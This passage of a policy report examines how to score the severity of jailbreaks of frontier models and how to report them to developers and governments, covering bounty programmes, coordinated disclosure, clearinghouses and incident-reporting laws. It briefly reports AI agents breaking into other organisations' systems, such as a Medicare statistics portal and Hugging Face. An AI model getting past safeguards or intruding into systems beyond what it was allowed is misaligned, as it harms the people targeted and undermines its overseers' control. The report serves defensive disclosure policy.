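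There is a decent reply, which Anthropic hints at when it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is roughly a product:

risk = gain × breadth × ease × availability

If each point on an axis stands for multiplying the risk by a fixed amount, adding points is correct, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This also explains the rule about zero gain. If the gain is zero, the product is zero, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which a scale from 0 to 4 can't represent. Stopping the calculation when the gain is zero has the same effect as a score of minus infinity. A 0 on breadth needs no such rule, because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do harm.

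The reply holds only if a point multiplies the harm by the same factor on every axis. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies the harm by ten and a point on any other axis only doubles it. A jailbreak with 3 points for gain and 2 elsewhere has a relative harm of 10³ × 2² = 4,000. Another with 1 point for gain and 5 elsewhere has a relative harm of 10 × 2⁵ = 320. The second is far less harmful but has the higher total, 6 rather than 5.

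Anthropic has given no evidence that its points are equal in this sense, and such evidence would be hard to collect. The sum sorts jailbreaks only roughly. Publishing all four scores along with the level would take no extra work and would let readers spot the cases it sorts badly.

### A baseline that moves

Measuring against current tools makes sense when a developer is deciding what to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum noted in its February 2026 report on cyber risks that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of January 2024, would give nearly every jailbreak of a current model a high score, so it would be useless for setting priorities.

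But a moving baseline can hide a large increase that happens in small steps. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time, and each of ten new models raises that rate by 3 percentage points. Measured against the previous model, no jailbreak shows a gain of more than 3 points, even though the attackers' success rate rises from 5% to 35%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) discusses this problem as "risk creep" and leaves open whether the baseline should be fixed or moving.

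The comparison is also somewhat circular. If two companies' models can both be jailbroken into finding the same flaw, each company can cite the other's model to score its own jailbreak at 0. Each is right that fixing only its own model would achieve nothing. Fixing both would stop the attacker, but scores of 0 give neither company a reason to fix its model first.

An assessor must also decide whether "existing tools" include jailbroken rival models. Grok 4.5, for example, was cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. If the assessor counts the jailbroken Grok as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 scores only for what Fable 5 does better. If the assessor counts Grok only with its safeguards working, the same jailbreak may score higher. Anthropic's draft mentions "comparable publicly deployed resources" but doesn't specify whether these include jailbroken models. Counting them is more realistic,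 but it means that weak safeguards on one developer's model can lower the scores for jailbreaks of other developers' models.

One option is to keep the moving baseline for individual jailbreaks and judge developers separately by a fixed standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* came with such a proposal, a minimum standard for safeguards that FAR.AI built entirely from defences that other developers already use. A company would be judged on whether it had those defences, regardless of what its rivals' models revealed.

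### Developers grading their own models

The developer usually has the best evidence about a jailbreak, including the model, the safeguards and the usage logs, but it also has the most to lose from a high severity score. Resilient Cyber compares developers scoring jailbreaks of their own models to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, which some do, and expects the same doubts about credibility.

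In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, criticizes AI companies that listen to outside testers' findings but contest their severity and decide alone when to update the safeguards. With a shared scale, a company could still contest the severity of a finding, but it would have to say which axis it disputed.

The rule against lowering a level stops a company from calculating an embarrassing score and then reducing it, but the company can still choose low scores to begin with. Capability gain is the obvious score to set low, because a 0 there makes everything else irrelevant. An assessor also chooses the models for comparison, the number of attempts and how much to count false alarms. Anthropic disclosed only the comparison models for its replay of Amazon's finding. Companies scoring a rival's model would be tempted to choose high scores.

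Ten assessors, some from outside the industry, could score the same 20 jailbreaks separately to test how much the rubric leaves to judgement. If two assessors agreed on each axis 80% of the time, and disagreements on one axis were independent of those on the others, they would agree on all four axes about 41% of the time. They might still choose the same level more often, since different totals can fall in the same band. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a trial.

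Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers jailbreaks and other problems such as poisoned training data. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also represented among the founders, along with NIST, the NSA and CISA, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

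### How many people a jailbreak could harm

None of the four CJS axes measures the number of victims. Breadth comes closest, since a technique that works on many targets can do widespread damage. The top score for capability gain also requires severe consequences. But a jailbreak that helps attackers break into a hobbyist's game server could get the same four scores as one that helps them break into a hospital.

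Differences in how many people an attack affects can be larger than anything the axes measure. Suppose one jailbreak raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in attacks that each affect 50 people, which adds five victims per attempt on average. Another raises the chance by only 1 point, but in attacks on a power company with 100,000 customers, which adds 1,000. The first would still look ten times as serious if severity were measured by the improvement in the attacker's chances.

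*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) recommends adding economic measures and more realistic models of attackers to cyber tests. It is difficult to estimate the number of victims from a test result. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that there are few published models of how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm, and builds one for a single case, in which AI helps attackers write self-spreading malware like WannaCry and NotPetya. Worms illustrate the problem well because one successful attack can spread to victims the attacker never chose.

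CVSS lets users adjust a severity score for their own systems. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak ratings to need a similar adjustment, because jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers. It doubts that most organisations will make the adjustment, as most never did with CVSS. For a public model such as Fable 5, there is no single organisation to make it. The developer can't know every system that an attacker might target, and a guess at the number of victims would probably be the least reliable part of the score.

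It therefore seems better to leave potential harm out of the sum and report it beside the level, with the assumptions stated. Defenders' interests should be reported there too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers whether a capability may also strengthen defence, which CJS leaves out. That omission is reasonable in a measure of severity, but a government deciding whether to withdraw a model from all users needs to know how many defenders would lose it.

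## Channels for reporting findings to developers and governments

Officials can judge a jailbreak's severity only if someone sends them good evidence. In June 2026 there was no agreed way to send it, and Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary by phone. Security researchers and software makers have had a routine for reporting flaws for decades, and most proposals for reporting jailbreaks use parts of it.

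### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately and keeps it secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the maker prepares a patch. The researcher can then publish, so customers learn why they should install the patch and the maker can't suppress the finding by ignoring it.

If the flaw affects several makers, the researcher can report it to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this work since 1988. The coordinator contacts the makers, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once the patches are out. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, call the arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and companies.

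AI developers use the same routine for ordinary software flaws. When Anthropic's models find flaws in other people's software, the company aims to send the maintainers human-reviewed reports, with suggested fixes where possible, at a pace that suits them. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders find in its own products, so that everyone can use the same label for a flaw.

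Jailbreaks don't seem to have a widely used equivalent of the CVE number. In June, at least five other companies reportedly contacted officials after Amazon did. With a shared identifier, officials could have checked how many different jailbreaks the companies were reporting.

### Where jailbreaks differ

A programmer can remove a software flaw by adding a missing length check, but a developer who trains a classifier on a reported jailbreak only makes the technique work less often, and a reworded version may still get through. Anthropic thinks software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

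An embargo that lasts "until the fix" therefore has no obvious end. Google has given a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks from its reward programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may block one class quickly and still have to deal with others.

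Jailbreaks of hosted models are in one respect easier to deal with than software vulnerabilities, because the developer updates its own servers and every user gets the new safeguards at once. Many customers take months to install a software patch. Publishing a jailbreak after the fix is therefore less dangerous than publishing a software vulnerability after the patch, at least for users of that model. Open-weight models don't have this advantage, because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded.

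The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. A software maker can look up whether its product contains a flawed shared component, but an AI developer usually has to try the prompt to learn whether its model is affected, so the finder must give a working jailbreak to more people, any of whom might leak it. If the finder tells only one developer and publishes once that developer has a fix, attackers can try the published version on other companies' models.

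Fixing a jailbreak can also make a model less useful to defenders, as happened when Fable 5's new classifier interrupted more ordinary coding. A developer may reasonably decide that a finding is too minor to justify this. From outside, that decision looks much like neglect, so a good reporting channel has to give the finder a reasoned answer even when the developer decides against a fix.

Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when staff cannot reproduce a report, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem appears about once in a hundred tries. At a 1% success rate, someone who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing, and it takes about 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing the problem at least once. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty does not pay for reports that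 lack enough detail to reproduce the issue. That is sensible for software, but a similar rule for jailbreaks would reject real findings unless finders reported their success rates.

### Reporting to the developer

What a researcher can report, and say afterwards, depends on the company and the kind of harm.

| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Confidentiality agreement | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
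| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | None |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | Yes | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None as a rule | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Google, AI reward programme | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Anthropic's cyber programme, run through HackerOne, has the most open terms. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that anyone can submit a finding, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic has also promised that a team will monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

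Anthropic's biology programme is far more restrictive. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the programme's harmful test questions secret, but that reason does not apply to a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works.

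Gleave and Barton-Cooper think the difference comes from outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber programme just after the government took Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, when the company badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing fits their explanation, though Anthropic may also think biological jailbreaks are more dangerous to discuss.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that accepts reports of outsiders hijacking a user's AI agent if the hijack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. A serious cyber jailbreak might qualify, but the researcher would not know until after doing the work.

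OpenAI (2026) made its private biology bounty permanent in July and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have a public cyber programme like the one for Fable 5. It clearly has the staff to handle one, because it promised to reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people reported them during GPT-5.6's release.

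Google directs people reporting findings to the feedback buttons in its products. When Gleave and Barton-Cooper used the buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe how they had obtained it, and they received no acknowledgement. Google says it keeps reconsidering what its reward programme should cover.

Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several very harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. This is one case from more than a year ago, but SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was later the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

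### The AI Frontiers critique

Gleave and Barton-Cooper published these complaints in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* on August 3, 2026. They object most strongly to confidentiality agreements with no end date. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the article why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

The agreements also make it unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. A researcher who refuses to sign can publish the jailbreak on social media, where attackers will see it before the developer has fixed it. Anthropic has written that without legitimate channels that pay well, some people may sell jailbreaks to criminals. By that reasoning, its cyber programme also has a weakness, because it lets researchers publish their findings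 but doesn't pay them. Anthropic does pay for biological jailbreaks, but researchers aren't free to publish those.

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the legal protection companies give ordinary security researchers may not cover it. Developers also have legal worries, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper see this as a possible reason for leaving reports unanswered. Ignoring a report would be a poor legal strategy, since the sender keeps a copy and a court would probably think worse of a company that had received a warning and done nothing.

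Both writers have a stake in the argument. FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has had his own report ignored. But the companies' published terms support most of what the two say about confidentiality. The writers go too far in saying that researchers outside the bounties have no safe place to report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, though the page includes no promise of a reply and no explanation of what the sender may publish.

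They ask developers to make four changes now:

1. Limit confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.
2. Publish the rubric for judging severity, ideally with appeals to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to sign off any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.
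3. Keep reporting channels open all year, for cyber as well as chemical, biological and nuclear risks.
4. Share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other developers regularly. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this among its members, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it.

The appeals process looks like the best value because it would cost little and would require a company that often overruled independent experts to explain why.

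A proposed later step is an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo. A finder would then have to submit a report only once. Developers would fund rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

Such a body would hold working jailbreaks for most leading models, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It could reduce the danger by deleting each jailbreak once the developer has fixed it, but then it could not test whether old jailbreaks work on new models. It would also depend on money from the companies it graded. Neither problem rules the idea out, and CERT/CC has handled secret software flaws for decades.

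In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers can still ignore the reports they receive.

### Reporting to the US government

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to give officials its new safeguards to test independently and to show them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.

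Anthropic did not define "significant". It classed Amazon's finding, which led to the export controls, as minor, so that finding might not have met the standard for telling the government. Tying the promise to a CJS level would make it clearer, although Anthropic would still choose the level.

Governments also need to tell companies where to send reports. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

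The vulnerability clearinghouse in the June 2 executive order at first seems like the right federal body to receive these findings. Section 2(d) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, told the Treasury to form it within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps to distribute patches.

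The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-backed clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, on July 14. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A database of unpatched flaws needs at least as much protection as a store of jailbreaks. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

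Anthropic's promise to join the clearinghouse is easy to confuse with its promise about jailbreaks because both appear in the same paragraph. Section 2(d) covers flaws in software and does not mention jailbreaks. If a jailbreak led a model to a new flaw in a popular program, the flaw would be reported to Gold Eagle, but there would still be no obvious place to report the prompting technique. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so Gold Eagle would have had nothing to patch.

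CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA receive each jailbreak report, reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, and try it on other companies' models. The two agencies would then rate its severity, share the results within the government and decide what the public could safely learn. The government would match its response to the rating. The agencies would also meet with developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

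This would have filled the biggest gap in June, because government testers could have at least begun comparing Fable 5 with other models before the order. Testing variants might also have shown whether the technique worked on harder code.

CNAS does not set a deadline for the testers, and officials who fear an attack will not wait long. Rerunning a few known prompts on other models might take a day or two, but a proper test on harder code would take much longer. The process would therefore need a quick preliminary rating and a temporary measure short of withdrawing the model from all users.

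The choice of agencies is also awkward, because the NSA had reportedly already wanted export controls before Amazon's test, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed them. CNAS's plan would also require the government to authorise disclosure, and it sets no date after which the finder could publish without that authorisation. CERT/CC's embargoes, by contrast, expire, so neither a company nor an agency can use them to hide an embarrassing finding permanently.

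The administration does not appear to have adopted the proposal. A researcher with a finding like Amazon's but no contacts in Washington still has no clear place to send it.

### What the law requires

After several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Fischer and Presta, writing for the think tank CEPA, found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. The main reporting requirements come from three US states and the European Union.

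| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
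| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

A test that gets dangerous information out of a model, with no attack afterwards, very probably does not count as an incident under the state laws. Fischer and Presta call California's definition narrow and find that none of the break-ins so far, in which AI agents got into other people's systems, clearly met it. Amazon's researchers got fixes for flaws in test code and one demonstration exploit, which is much further from an incident than those break-ins. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were more serious, but they came from authorised testing and seem to have harmed nobody.

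A harmless test probably also falls outside the EU's definition of a serious incident, though this is less certain. The definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches, but getting a model to write exploit code doesn't by itself breach anyone's system.

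Companies may still find it wise to report incidents when it is unclear whether they have to. OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it was required to. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. This response might encourage other companies to send fuller reports, or to send none when they think they have a good legal argument for not reporting.

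Even if the laws had applied in June, their deadlines would not have required a report before the government imposed export controls. If Anthropic learned of the bypass on June 11, a 72-hour limit would have expired on June 14, two days after the controls. California's 15-day limit would have expired on June 26, when the government was already letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again.

These rules also do not seem to bind a cloud provider that tests another company's model. Every duty that Fischer and Presta describe falls on developers. Amazon develops its own models, but it did not develop Fable 5. On their account, Amazon had no clear legal duty to tell Anthropic or the government about its finding, and no rule governed whom it should tell first. Its contract with Anthropic may contain such a duty, but the terms do not appear to be public.

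Legislators could extend the duty to cloud providers, which often have the staff to find serious jailbreaks and which sell the affected models to thousands of customers. A sensible rule would require a provider to tell the developer about every finding, but the government only about those above an agreed severity. Having to report every jailbreak to the government would overwhelm officials with trivial ones and might discourage companies from testing at all.

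### What a useful report contains

Any report has to include enough detail for someone who did not see the test to judge the finding. Seven pieces of information would cover most of what an official needs, but few of them are public for Amazon's test.

| Item | What to record | What is public about Amazon's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, the date and the service used | Fable 5, but not which service |
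| Safeguards | Which were switched on, and which model answered | Fable 5 refused one request, so some were on |
| Attempts | Successes, failures, hours and the testers' skill | Nothing |
| Outputs | Full answers, and any work that people did by hand | A summary, with differing accounts of who wrote the exploit code |
| Baseline | The same requests on other models and tools | Anthropic's results, with little about its method |
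| Severity | A score on each axis, with reasons | "Minor", according to Anthropic |
| Developer's reply | What it reproduced, disputes and plans to fix | Anthropic's public statements |

A report needs the test date as well as the model's name to identify what the testers attacked. Fable 5, for example, had different classifiers on June 9 and July 1. Without a date, an official could restrict a model over a weakness its developer has already fixed.

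The safeguards in place during a test determine whether it measured the model's ability or what the public could get from the model. A report on Fable 5 must also show that the answer did not come from Opus 4.8, the usual fallback for blocked requests.

Officials need to know how many attempts the testers made, and how skilled the testers were, to estimate how many attackers could repeat the result. Anyone checking the finding also needs the number of attempts to decide how long to keep trying before concluding that the finding is wrong.

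Full outputs let a specialist run the code and see whether it works. Excerpts tend to leave out errors, and a spoken summary leaves out nearly everything. Anthropic said that the government at first gave it only a spoken summary. Full outputs can also help attackers, so the finder should put them in a separate annex for the few people who will reproduce the test. The annex should identify any step done by hand, because a novice might not be able to do it.

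The baseline comparison takes the most work and usually matters most, because it shows whether attackers could get the same help from other models if this one were withdrawn. Testers should send the same requests to other models, with the same number of attempts, and count false alarms. They should also include some problems that the other models often fail to solve.

Officials can use a severity score to compare the finding with earlier ones, but they also need the score on each axis and the reasons for it. If the finder and the developer each score the jailbreak before seeing the other's scores, officials will know where the two disagree.

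The report should include the developer's reply, because the developer knows things the finder does not, such as whether the model refused a request only as a precaution. The reply should also estimate how many legitimate users a fix would disrupt. Developers have an incentive to play findings down or to delay, so the finder should be free to send the report without a reply after a fixed time. Two days would be reasonable for an urgent finding.
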